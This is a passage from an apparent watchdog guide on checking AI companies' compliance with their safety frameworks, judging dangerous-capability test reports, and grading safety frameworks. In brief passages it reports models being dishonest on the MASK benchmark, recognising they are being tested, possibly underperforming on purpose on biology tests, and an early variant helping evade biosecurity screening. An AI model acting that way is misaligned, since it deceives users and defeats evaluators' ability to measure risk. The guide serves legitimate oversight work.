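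The framework has no exception for coding models. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch made the same comparison in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* and reached the same result. xAI's best defence is that the framework's introduction describes the thresholds as ones it "may utilize", but the company called the MASK limit its acceptance criterion for deployment, and a model that scores 71.9% fails it. xAI had not replied to Stein-Perlman's criticism when he republished his post a week later. California's law was not yet in force, so the state's Attorney General could not act either.

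This is the clearest breach among these cases because xAI set a number and published a result on the same scale. The company's other numerical promise was that its models would answer fewer than one in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions from an internal set. Readers can't check that promise from the Grok Code Fast 1 card, which gives no result for the set. The card reports that the model answered none of the questions in a broader test of harmful requests, but a result on a different test doesn't show whether xAI met its limit.

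Even a numerical limit can be ambiguous if the company doesn't specify how it will run the test. A month later, xAI released Grok 4 Fast, which users can run with or without a reasoning step. Microsoft's product page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* gives a dishonesty rate of 0.47 with reasoning and 0.63 without. The model passes only with reasoning, and the framework doesn't specify which mode counts. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) concluded that the model presented a low overall risk of loss of control.

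A watchdog's own account can contain errors, as with the figure for a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking. Gallagher writes that the model had "an honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold". But xAI's limit applies to dishonesty, and the company's earlier card reports MASK as a dishonesty rate. An honesty rate of 49% would not be enough to tell whether the model had passed, because a model can also evade a question or have no consistent belief about it. For Grok 2, Stein-Perlman gives 63% lies, 14% honest answers and 23% for everything else. So 49% is almost certainly the dishonesty rate, which would put the model just inside the limit. It would be safer to take the label from xAI's card for that model when repeating the number.

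Later checks have to use different documents, because xAI replaced the framework with a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework on 31 December 2025 and issued another version in June 2026. The test has also changed. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports results on "a modified version of the MASK dataset", so they may not be comparable with the 71.9% figure.

xAI's documents also show why a watchdog should save its own copies. According to Stein-Perlman, the first version of the Grok 4 card mentioned testing by the UK AI Security Institute. xAI removed the mention on 21 or 22 August 2025 without announcing it, and left "Last updated: August 20" at the top. Someone who opened the card in September could not have known that the text had changed. The company has since improved on this. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has a dated change log, which records that five days after publication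 xAI corrected several results, including the one for MASK.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

A company can also avoid a breach by changing its promise or by giving the regulator a different one. Gallagher says Anthropic did both. She judges that its Responsible Scaling Policy had been the strongest safety commitment of any frontier developer, because it committed the company to add particular safeguards when a model reached particular abilities, or else to pause. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher calls this framework much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached.

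A watchdog that found Anthropic in breach of the scaling policy could therefore publicize the breach, but it might have no legal case to take to California. A watchdog that checked the compliance framework would probably find no breach, since Gallagher believes Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to comply with. This is partly why the first of the seven steps exists, and a group should do it before spending hours on the others.

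In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of the scaling policy and dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, a senior figure at the company who had helped design the original policy, said publicly that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not think this had led the company to make unreasonable decisions. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not sensibly bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Neither statement, as Gallagher quotes them, explains why the legally binding document is the weaker one.

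Companies decide for themselves whether a model has reached a threshold, and Karnofsky describes a commercial reason to decide that it hasn't. This matters for every check in this section. OpenAI faced such a decision when it assessed the autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex with tests it considered inadequate. This isn't evidence that OpenAI decided dishonestly, but it gives outsiders a reason to ask for evidence when a company decides that a model hasn't reached a threshold, as well as when it decides that one has.

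Outsiders can catch a change like Anthropic's only by comparing saved versions of the policy. The comparison can show whether the new rules are weaker, but that finding bears on whether the rules are adequate rather than whether Anthropic complied with them, because Anthropic can't break a promise it has withdrawn.

### Reporting a breach that the company denies

Gallagher points out that when people dispute whether a company broke its own rules, no independent body exists to settle the question before the model is released. The dispute may first be discussed publicly in a news story by a reporter who has a few days at most and has to summarise a table of conditions in one paragraph.

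On the day Fortune published its story about the February allegation, it moved OpenAI's denial higher and changed the headline to make clear that the company disputed the claim. It also clarified that the note in the system card was OpenAI's attempt to explain wording it considered ambiguous. The update at the foot of the page lists all three changes. They didn't alter the evidence, but each made it harder for readers to mistake an accusation for a finding. Reporters can avoid such corrections by putting the denial near the top of the first draft and quoting the disputed rule in full.

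The legal status of a promise is also easy to get wrong. In February, Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding under California law, but in July called the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment "rather than a legal requirement". OpenAI chose the framework's contents voluntarily, but SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes to comply with the law. A company can have more than one framework, as Anthropic does, so a reporter has to ask the company which one the law covers.

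Small errors give a company an easy way to discredit a sound complaint. The July article misspells Johnston's name as "Johnson", and Gallagher's article reports an honesty rate that should almost certainly be a dishonesty rate. Neither error affects the main argument. A second reader checking against the original documents would probably have caught both in less than an hour.

A watchdog should also keep following each complaint after the first story about it. The February dispute over autonomy seemed settled once OpenAI explained what its rule meant, but by July that explanation had become the best evidence against the company. Johnston could use it because his group had kept a record of it.

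## Judging whether test results support a safety claim

OpenAI defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex with a test result, but its critics could not judge the test's quality. Many safety claims are based on a score like this. A model that gets 60% on a biology test might be harmless or dangerous, depending on what the questions covered and how well a trained biologist would score.

### How a score becomes a safety claim

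Suppose a company wants to show that its model can't help a novice make a biological weapon. It picks a skill the novice would need, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed, and tests the model on it. If the questions measure something else, such as memory for textbook facts, the score provides little evidence about the claim.

The testers then have to draw out the model's full abilities, which is called elicitation. They can let the model reason at length, give it tools and allow several attempts. If they do this badly, the results will understate what a determined user could get the model to do.

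The score also needs a comparison, usually human experts' score on the same questions (the human baseline). The company needs a threshold score that would have led it to add safeguards or delay the release, because otherwise it could call any result acceptable. Finally, a risk report should explain why a novice with this model's help would still fail to make the weapon.

A low score supports a safety claim much better than a high one. Tests are usually easier than the real task, so a model that fails the test despite good elicitation will probably fail at the task too. A high score could mean that the model is dangerous, or only that the test was too easy. For this reason, Ho and Berg (2025) call high scores on biology tests "highly ambiguous" in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI.

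### OpenAI's o3 and a virology test

OpenAI released its model o3 on 16 April 2025 and rated it below High for biology. In the system card, it wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". o3 scored 59% on one of the reported tests, an early variant of the Virology Capabilities Test, made by the biosecurity group SecureBio. The questions are about fixing problems in laboratory work with viruses, and their writers aimed to test practical knowledge that people can't look up online.

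*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines how OpenAI reported this test. The table shows what outsiders can learn about each step from the score to the rating.

| Step | What outsiders know about o3 | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI tested | Solving virology laboratory problems by picking one right answer | A lay reader can check the format. A specialist has to judge whether the skill matters. |
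| Elicitation | Only some details of how OpenAI ran the test | Only someone with unpublished data |
| Human baseline | Expert virologists average 22.1% on a harder version | A lay reader, who should check that people and model took the same version |
| Deciding score | OpenAI published no result that would have changed its rating | Only someone with unpublished data |
| Step to real harm | OpenAI didn't explain why a novice would still fail | A specialist, and only in part |

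The question format changed how o3 compared with the older model o1. OpenAI asked for a single correct answer, while SecureBio recommends asking for every correct answer on the list, which is much harder. Both models scored 59% in OpenAI's version, so o3 seemed no better than o1. When SecureBio tested them with its own format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A lay reader could have found OpenAI's format in the card but had no reason to worry about it on release day, because SecureBio published its recommended method later.

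The harder version also allows a fair comparison with humans. The virologists who took it averaged 22.1%, with internet access and questions in their own specialities, and o3 scored about twice as high. Comparing the virologists' score with the 59% would exaggerate the model's lead, because they took the harder version.

On this evidence, o3 looks more capable than its rating suggests. OpenAI may still have had a good reason for the rating. For instance, a novice who gets excellent advice could lack the manual skill to follow it. A virologist could have assessed that argument if OpenAI had published it. Three months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a product in the same family as o3, as High for biology and chemistry, according to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*. ChatGPT agent could also browse the web and run code, so the later decision doesn't show that the earlier one was wrong.

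### Stein-Perlman's complaints about three companies

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch argued that the three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, failed to explain why their published results, which often looked strong, showed that their models were safe.

In biology, OpenAI reported four tests for o3. The model scored close to the maximum on one and matched or beat human experts on the rest. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores, and its conclusion depended partly on open-ended testing that it didn't describe. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 might be dangerous but that the smaller Sonnet 4 was not. It gave thresholds for many tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests determined its conclusion. It repeatedly noted that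 Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but Stein-Perlman replied that a model can be less capable than a dangerous model and still be dangerous.

Stein-Perlman had similar complaints about cybersecurity. OpenAI said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges, yet one of its products had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI didn't say what score would count as sufficient. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 did "generally" better than an earlier model on three simulated networks but gave no score. The earlier model had passed two of the three. He thought Google DeepMind's results were low enough to suggest that its models were safe, although the company also left out its thresholds.

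He found one of the problems by comparing two cards, which a lay reader could also do. In the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic wrote that the model had done so well on the LAB-Bench biology questions that the test could no longer rule out danger. In the next card, Anthropic reported that the new models were below the threshold on LAB-Bench, but it didn't repeat the warning.

Elicitation is harder to check, because an outsider usually needs a second result on the same test, and Stein-Perlman had only a few. On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got 0.21 from a model that had scored 0.51 when METR tested it. Anthropic warned that the two scores weren't directly comparable, so weak elicitation may explain only part of the difference. Meta had concluded from low scores that its models couldn't do much harm in cyberattacks. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation,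 and the result on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman didn't think Meta's model was dangerous, but the test had not shown that it was safe.

A change in scoring can have almost as large an effect. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. Stein-Perlman called his examples cherry-picked, since companies publish too little for anyone to measure how common weak elicitation is.

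Nobody commenting on the post said they spoke for one of the three companies. One commenter defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that test questions leave out much of what makes real work difficult, such as keeping track of a long project. If that is right, a model could beat experts on a test and still be of little practical use. But the tests would then also be nearly worthless as evidence of safety, and the commenter agreed that Anthropic should explain its reasoning better. Stein-Perlman himself doubted that test results much influence what companies do.

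Within three months, the companies' claims had changed. By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were all saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities and that safeguards kept them safe. Anthropic later explained that its models had improved so much on its tests that it could no longer confidently rule out their giving dangerous help to people with basic scientific training. Stein-Perlman's follow-up, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, therefore examined the safeguards instead. He thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that theirs could withstand misuse, while Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing and xAI had not explained what its "filters" were.

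That change settled part of the dispute, since nobody has to prove that a model is incapable once its developer assumes it is capable. But at the next level of capability, companies still have to show that their models can't help experts create new weapons, and they use similar tests to do it.

### A checklist for reports on biology tests

Stein-Perlman chose his own examples, so his analysis can't show how much of the necessary information was missing overall. The checklist *STREAM (ChemBio)*, published in August 2025, makes it possible to measure this for chemistry and biology tests. In it, McCaslin, Alaga, Nedungadi and colleagues list what a developer should disclose about a test so that outsiders can interpret the result. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies.

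STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the test's relevance to a threat, how testers built and graded it, elicitation, the model's results, the comparison with people, and the conclusions. A report gets one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for including only the minimum, and nothing otherwise. A company that withholds a detail for security reasons can still get credit if a third party vouches for the missing part. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so fewer than 28 apply to any one test.

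In October 2025, Reed and colleagues applied the checklist to the cards for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For o3, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria on ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory instructions, and 8 of 22 on a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result on any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. These counts include partly met criteria, which earn only half a point each, so OpenAI's 11 could be worth as little as 5.5 points.

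The companies could improve a good deal by copying each other. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one of the three developers' cards. For its virology result, Google DeepMind reported the margin of error but no human scores, while the other two reported human scores but no margin of error.

When Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google DeepMind's chart, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. The comparison is unfair on the virology test, because the experts had again taken the harder version. Even so, the added scores show how much a reader can miss when a model card compares a model only with its predecessors.

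None of the companies met the other seven criteria. They didn't publish a sample question, fully describe their elicitation, or specify a concrete result that would have changed their conclusions. Anthropic, for instance, used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, so readers can't tell whether the questions called for facts or a workable plan. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the dangerous details removed, as OpenAI did in 2024.

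All three graders had helped write STREAM, and they scored cards that came out before it existed. They concede that reasonable people could disagree with some of their scores. To limit the effect of personal judgement, two of them scored most tests separately, and then all three discussed the results. They also let the companies' safety teams object.

The checklist measures how well a company reports its tests, not how safe its model is, so a company could get full marks for a report on a dangerous model. STREAM also leaves out trials with human participants and experts' attempts to get harmful help from the model, two kinds of evidence that companies increasingly rely on. Reed and colleagues recommended repeating the exercise for newer models, but nobody appears to have published a later scoring.

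### From a test to a weapon

Even if developers reported their tests perfectly, outsiders would still have to judge what the results show about the risk of real harm. In June 2025, Ho and Berg looked at eight developers' biology tests and found that multiple-choice and similar tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models already had near-perfect scores on most of the public ones.

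ProtocolQA tests whether models can find errors inserted into published laboratory instructions. But someone trying to make a weapon could download the correct instructions, so it isn't clear what a good score implies about the danger. Ho and Berg consider SecureBio's virology test much more informative because it deals with practical problems in work with viruses, but they are still reluctant to conclude from written answers that a novice would succeed in a laboratory.

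Sceptics argue that making a weapon requires manual skills that people learn only by doing, as well as expensive equipment that is hard to obtain unnoticed. Companies' written tests cover neither very well. Ho and Berg take these objections seriously but point out that virology experts don't treat manual skill as the main obstacle, and that many people already have access to laboratories.

A trial with people comes closer to measuring whether an AI model would help someone cause harm. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one that Anthropic ran. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of steps.

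Readers who know no biology could find a problem with the threshold Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic set it at five times the internet-only group's score of 25%, which is 125%. If the highest possible score was 100%, no model could have reached the threshold, however dangerous it was. Ho and Berg note that the scale might have gone above 100%, but Anthropic didn't publish the range, even though doing so wouldn't have helped anyone make a weapon.

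Someone with a written plan still has much to do before they have a weapon. Anthropic said it was unsure how results like these translate to the real world and that it was funding longer studies of laboratory skill. Such studies may exaggerate the danger if participants get a working laboratory that an attacker would have to build, or understate it if participants give up sooner than an attacker would. In a study of novices published in February 2026, Zhang and colleagues started from the premise that it "remains unclear" whether AI models help novices more than the internet does, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. They tested tasks done on a computer, so their results can't show whether novices could do the work in a laboratory.

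Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They also thought Anthropic was largely right to strengthen its safeguards, because the tests couldn't rule the danger out. This fits with Stein-Perlman's analysis, although the two can sound opposed. Inconclusive evidence like this can't show that a model is safe or that it is dangerous, so the outcome depends on whether the company has to prove safety or a critic has to prove danger. Outsiders should therefore check which standard the company set for itself in its safety framework.

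### What the 2026 cards explain

OpenAI has since published some of the missing information. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has separate sections for the biology tests used to assess the High level, those used to assess Critical, and others that OpenAI ran for information. The o3 card gave readers no such guide to which results mattered. OpenAI also seems to have adopted the harder kind of virology test, since the contents list of its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life-science research model, includes "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting".

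Some tests still lack a score that separates worrying results from reassuring ones. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a new test in which the model ran several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. OpenAI wrote that it did "not yet have an indicative threshold" for a worrying result. Because OpenAI disclosed this, readers can give the test little weight as evidence for or against safety.

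OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to look for ideas for new biological threats using a version of the model without safeguards. The experts reported that the model struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. OpenAI withheld the details because publishing them could be dangerous. That seems reasonable, but it means outsiders have to rely on the two experts' judgment without seeing the evidence behind it.

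Anthropic still supports safety conclusions by comparing one model with another. It divides chemical and biological ability into CB-1, which concerns known weapons, and CB-2, which concerns new ones. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic put the model below CB-2 and assessed its risk in this area as no greater than that of Mythos 5. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic supported its conclusion about automated AI research by noting that the model did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test.

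This argument is sound if the verdict on Mythos 5 was right. But Anthropic had called its decision to place that model below CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A reader checking such a comparison needs the stronger model's card, which contains the tests that support the conclusion.

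Google published far more for Gemini 4 Argon than for Gemini 2.5 Pro, including a 217-page safety report, but Mowshowitz still complained in *Gemini 4 Argon* that he often had no way to tell what a score meant. He also noticed that Google sometimes compared the new model with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that the new model always came out ahead. Any reader can check for this by noting which older model appears in each chart.

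Newer models also make elicitation harder, because they more often recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The newer model did slightly worse on the High-level biology tests, and Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worried that it might be deliberately underperforming. He had no proof, and the lower scores could have another cause. But if a model deliberately answers badly, testers cannot get a reliable score however hard they try.

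### Where expert readers get stuck

People who know the subject can learn more from the same documents. In September 2026, for example, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the conclusion in Anthropic's card that the model fell short of CB-2. The reviewers agreed that this was likely, given the public evidence, and listed what they couldn't establish.

Anthropic relied heavily on experts who judged how useful the model was. There may have been fewer than ten of them, and only three assessed the help it gave with chemical weapons. With so few people, one unusually strict or generous expert could have changed the overall assessment.

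The reviewers also suspected weak elicitation in a test of designing RNA sequences. Anthropic told human participants to spend no more than two to three hours on it. The model could use tools for two hours and process a million tokens (fragments of text), which would cost about $50. The reviewers estimated that researchers earn $150 to $250 an hour and concluded that the people received two to ten times the model's resources. At those rates, the people's time would cost $300 to $750, or six to fifteen times as much as the tokens, so the reviewers' lower range may allow for the computer hardware the model also used. The model might have done better with a bigger budget, but only Anthropic could show whether it would have, by publishing scores at several budgets.

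The reviewers could make this criticism only because Anthropic had disclosed the limits on the test. Stein-Perlman usually had less information than this in 2025. The reviewers had no similar way to check the experts' judgements. Anthropic had let outside organisations examine the model for other dangers but disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological dangers, which the reviewers called "highly concerning".

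Missing evidence limits experts in other fields too. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated AI research, it noted that the report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised. Some problems also never reach the public version of a model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with its outer filters off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which fixed it before launch.

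### Questions to ask without running the test

A reporter or campaigner can put these questions to a developer's press office:

1. Which tests decided the rating, and which did you run only for information?
2. What result would have led to a higher rating, and did you write it down before testing? If the company says it weighed the evidence as a whole, ask for one example of a finding that would have changed its mind.
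3. Can you publish one sample question and answer, with the dangerous details removed?
4. Did the human experts take the same version of the test as the model, with similar time and tools?
5. How many attempts did the model get, and was its score still rising when you stopped adding time or computing power?
6. Did the model show signs of knowing that it was taking a test, and how did you allow for that?
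7. If the model is safe because it is weaker than another one, which tests show that the other one is safe?
8. Who outside the company has seen the evidence you can't publish, and are they free to say whether they agree with you?
9. Did you test the safeguards over long conversations? Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reports that Anthropic argued in November 2026 that tests with a single prompt may miss how models behave in real use.
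10. Have you repeated the safeguard tests since launch? SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found that the share of harmless biology questions one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57% in early November.

Other questions are better for an independent biologist or security researcher, who can often answer them from the published card in a short call:

1. Could a model get this score and still be useless to a novice? Could it do badly here and still help one?
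2. Which difficult step in causing the harm does the test leave out?
3. Would you have tested the model differently, and would you expect a higher score?
4. Do you agree with the company's conclusion, and what unpublished result would you most like to see? The expert's answer to the second part can go straight back to the company as the next question.

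## Grading companies against a list of criteria

Few outsiders have time to ask a dozen companies questions like these. When one group grades all of them and publishes the results, everyone else can skip most of the reading. A reporter who wants to compare Microsoft's safety framework with Amazon's can look up two scores in a minute, then open the grader's notes if either surprises her.

### How graders reach a score

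In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve companies for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI developers manage risk. They chose criteria, such as whether a company has an executive in charge of risk, and weighted each by how important they thought it was. They then looked for relevant passages in each company's safety framework.

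Anthropic's framework makes a "Responsible Scaling Officer" responsible for carrying out the policy. The graders gave this 75% because they couldn't tell whether the officer makes decisions about risk or advises the people who do. No other company scored above 25% on this criterion. The graders published the quotation from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so anyone who disagrees can see what to dispute.

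A grader should also let each company respond to its draft scores, since its staff may know of a passage the grader missed. When Reed and colleagues graded reports on biology tests, they let companies object. Stelling and colleagues don't mention this step in their account of the method.

### Four designs

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), an early proposal from researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sets out seven criteria that graders mark from A to F. Two criteria, credibility and robustness, concern whether the framework would keep risk acceptably low. Three concern whether the company is likely to follow it (feasibility, compliance, and whether staff have the power to carry it out). The last two are transparency and external scrutiny. The criteria have 21 indicators between them, such as whether evidence supports the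 company's account of how its rules reduce risk. The paper contains grades only for made-up frameworks.

SaferAI's list is much more detailed. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, which they based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave less credit for "we may" than for "we will". Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best provisions from all 12 frameworks for each criterion would score 51%, so most companies could improve a good deal by adopting provisions that others already have.

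Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded 16 companies on how well they had kept the same eight commitments, which each had signed in 2023 or 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, giving 480 judgements, and accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 criteria, Apple satisfied four, and the average score was 53%.

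Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses the widest range of evidence. Its Summer edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected company documents, news reports, benchmark results and answers to its own survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0), followed by OpenAI with 2.28. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In the area covering plans for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, the best grade was a D+.

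These projects can rank the same two companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework commits it to more explicit analysis of how harm could occur. The Future of Life Institute, which also considered research, incidents and treatment of whistleblowers, gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+. A reporter who quotes either ranking should say what the graders looked at.

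The scales differ too. For its area on safety frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, but its own experts did the grading. They gave Anthropic a B-, while SaferAI gave it 34%, which would be a failing grade in most schools. The experts had a later version of Anthropic's policy, but unlike SaferAI, they also weren't comparing it with a nuclear power station's documentation.

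### How much the weights matter

Readers can recalculate a grade from SaferAI's published scores. Risk identification, one of the four areas SaferAI grades, has three parts. The table shows the scores for Meta and OpenAI, calculated from the individual criteria to one decimal place.

| Part of risk identification | Weight | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering known risks | 40% | 17.5% | 62.5% |
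| Looking for unknown risks | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Analysing how each risk could lead to harm | 40% | 40.5% | 18.4% |
| **Score with these weights** | | **23.2%** | **32.4%** |
| **Score with weights of 20%, 20% and 60%** | | **27.8%** | **23.5%** |

Meta's risk identification score is 0.4 × 17.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 40.5, or 23.2%. Someone might reasonably give more weight to working out how an attack would unfold than to listing the right categories of danger. Moving 20 percentage points of weight from the first part to the third puts Meta ahead of OpenAI. Risk identification counts for only a quarter of the overall grade, so Meta's overall grade rises by about one point and OpenAI's falls by about two.

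The order at the top depends more on how the areas are weighted. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% in the four areas, and OpenAI scored 32%, 28%, 38% and 35%. With equal weights, Anthropic leads by one point, mostly because of the last area, governance. If governance counted for less than about 19% and the other three areas were weighted equally, OpenAI would lead. With governance at 10%, for example, OpenAI would lead by 32.9% to 31.3%.

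The paper is inconsistent about OpenAI's governance score. Stelling and colleagues give 39% in their discussion instead of 35%, and with that figure OpenAI ties exactly with Anthropic. But no company's overall score moves by more than three points when the weight on governance drops to 10%, and Anthropic and OpenAI stay well ahead of the other ten. The paper is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic beats OpenAI, though its finding that most frameworks score 20% or less holds up.

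Counting every question equally still gives some commitments more weight than others. Wang and colleagues did this with 30 questions, seven from the commitment on public reporting and only two from the one on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much. On this method Google scores higher than Microsoft, 77% to 73%. A chart in the same paper averages the eight commitments equally, and there Microsoft leads 74% to 72%.

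The Future of Life Institute let its experts decide how to weight the indicators within each area. The institute acknowledges that this makes grading less consistent, but it wanted experts to emphasise what they considered most critical. The choice of indicators also involves value judgements. One of the ten on information sharing is whether a company completed the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, though a company could disagree with that call and still be open about its tests.

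Alaga and colleagues advise against giving a single overall grade. They describe a framework that gets an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else. If an A is worth four points and an F zero, the framework averages 2.86, a B- on the institute's scale, even though nobody has reason to think it would work. They suggest that a grader who wants one number could multiply the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance instead of adding them, so that an ineffective framework would score zero.

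Numerical scores are safer to quote than letter grades, which add another arbitrary cutoff. The institute's table of overall grades appears to round down, so Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. Elsewhere in the report, however, the institute calls OpenAI's 2.28 a C+.

### The hours behind a round of grading

None of the three projects that graded real companies reports how many hours its graders worked, but the number of scores allows a rough estimate. The estimate assumes that one person needs 30 minutes to find the evidence on one criterion for one company, choose a score and write down the reasons. SaferAI's graders wrote more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions, or about 130 words per score. At 15 minutes per score, they would have had to write more than 500 words an hour while also finding the evidence, so 30 minutes seems more realistic.

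| Project | Work | Assumed time | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | 780 scores, each checked by two more people | 30 minutes to score, 5 per check | 520 |
| Wang and colleagues | 480 judgements made twice, with 117 disagreements discussed by four people | 30 minutes per judgement, 10 per person per disagreement | 558 |
| Future of Life Institute | 333 entries of evidence, then 252 grades if each expert covered four areas | 30 minutes per entry, 15 per grade | 230 |
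| Alaga and colleagues' rubric, if 20 experts graded 12 frameworks | 1,680 grades | 10 minutes per grade | 280 |

The two-person watchdog in the reading plan had 168 hours a month for system cards. A round of grading like SaferAI's would take all of those hours for about three months. With GovAI's rubric, grading the 21 indicators separately would triple the time needed from 280 hours to 840, and Alaga and colleagues warn that this will often take too long.

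Using someone else's grades takes far less time. At five minutes each, a reader could check 20 of SaferAI's scores against the quoted passages in under two hours. If most of them seem fair, she has some reason to trust the other 760.

### Who the graders are and whether they agree

Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to do the grading. A survey would ideally use more than 20 independent experts, though they admit that recruiting that many will often be impossible. In a Delphi study, the experts would also discuss their reasons in a workshop and could then change their grades. An audit would give graders confidential documents and interviews with staff, but it would take the longest and depend on the company's cooperation.

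In practice, researchers have mostly done the grading themselves. At SaferAI, one researcher scored three of the areas and another scored governance, then two colleagues reviewed all the scores. They kept revising until disagreements were "minimal" but published no rate of agreement. Because the reviewers started from existing scores, they may have agreed more than if they had scored separately. SaferAI also discloses that it had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, which is a reason to treat that rank with some caution.

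Wang and colleagues measured agreement properly, by having two of the four authors independently score all 480 pairs of company and question. The two agreed on 363 pairs (75.6%), and all four authors then discussed the rest. They call this substantial agreement, but the questions had only two possible answers, so two scorers who each said yes at random 53% of the time would have agreed on about half the pairs. Reading the evidence therefore removed only about half the disagreement expected from guessing. Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to vague commitments, such as one to "protecting children", and to differences in how much detail companies published.

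The Future of Life Institute chose its panel for expertise and a lack of conflicts of interest. The panel includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode. Encode's general counsel publicly rejected OpenAI's reading of its own framework in February. The experts received the evidence on 3 June and the institute published the results in July, so they had eight weeks at most. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential. This may help them to be frank, but outsiders can't tell whether a C means all the graders chose C or some chose A and others F. Their comments show they disagreed about companies with little public evidence. Some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

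Publishing every score lets readers catch mistakes. In their text, Wang and colleagues list Palantir among eleven companies with no points for protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model. But in their chart of individual scores, Palantir gets all three points. This explains the paper's two averages for that commitment, 17% and 23%. A reader could look up the published justification for each point to see which score is right.

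### Credit for what companies publish

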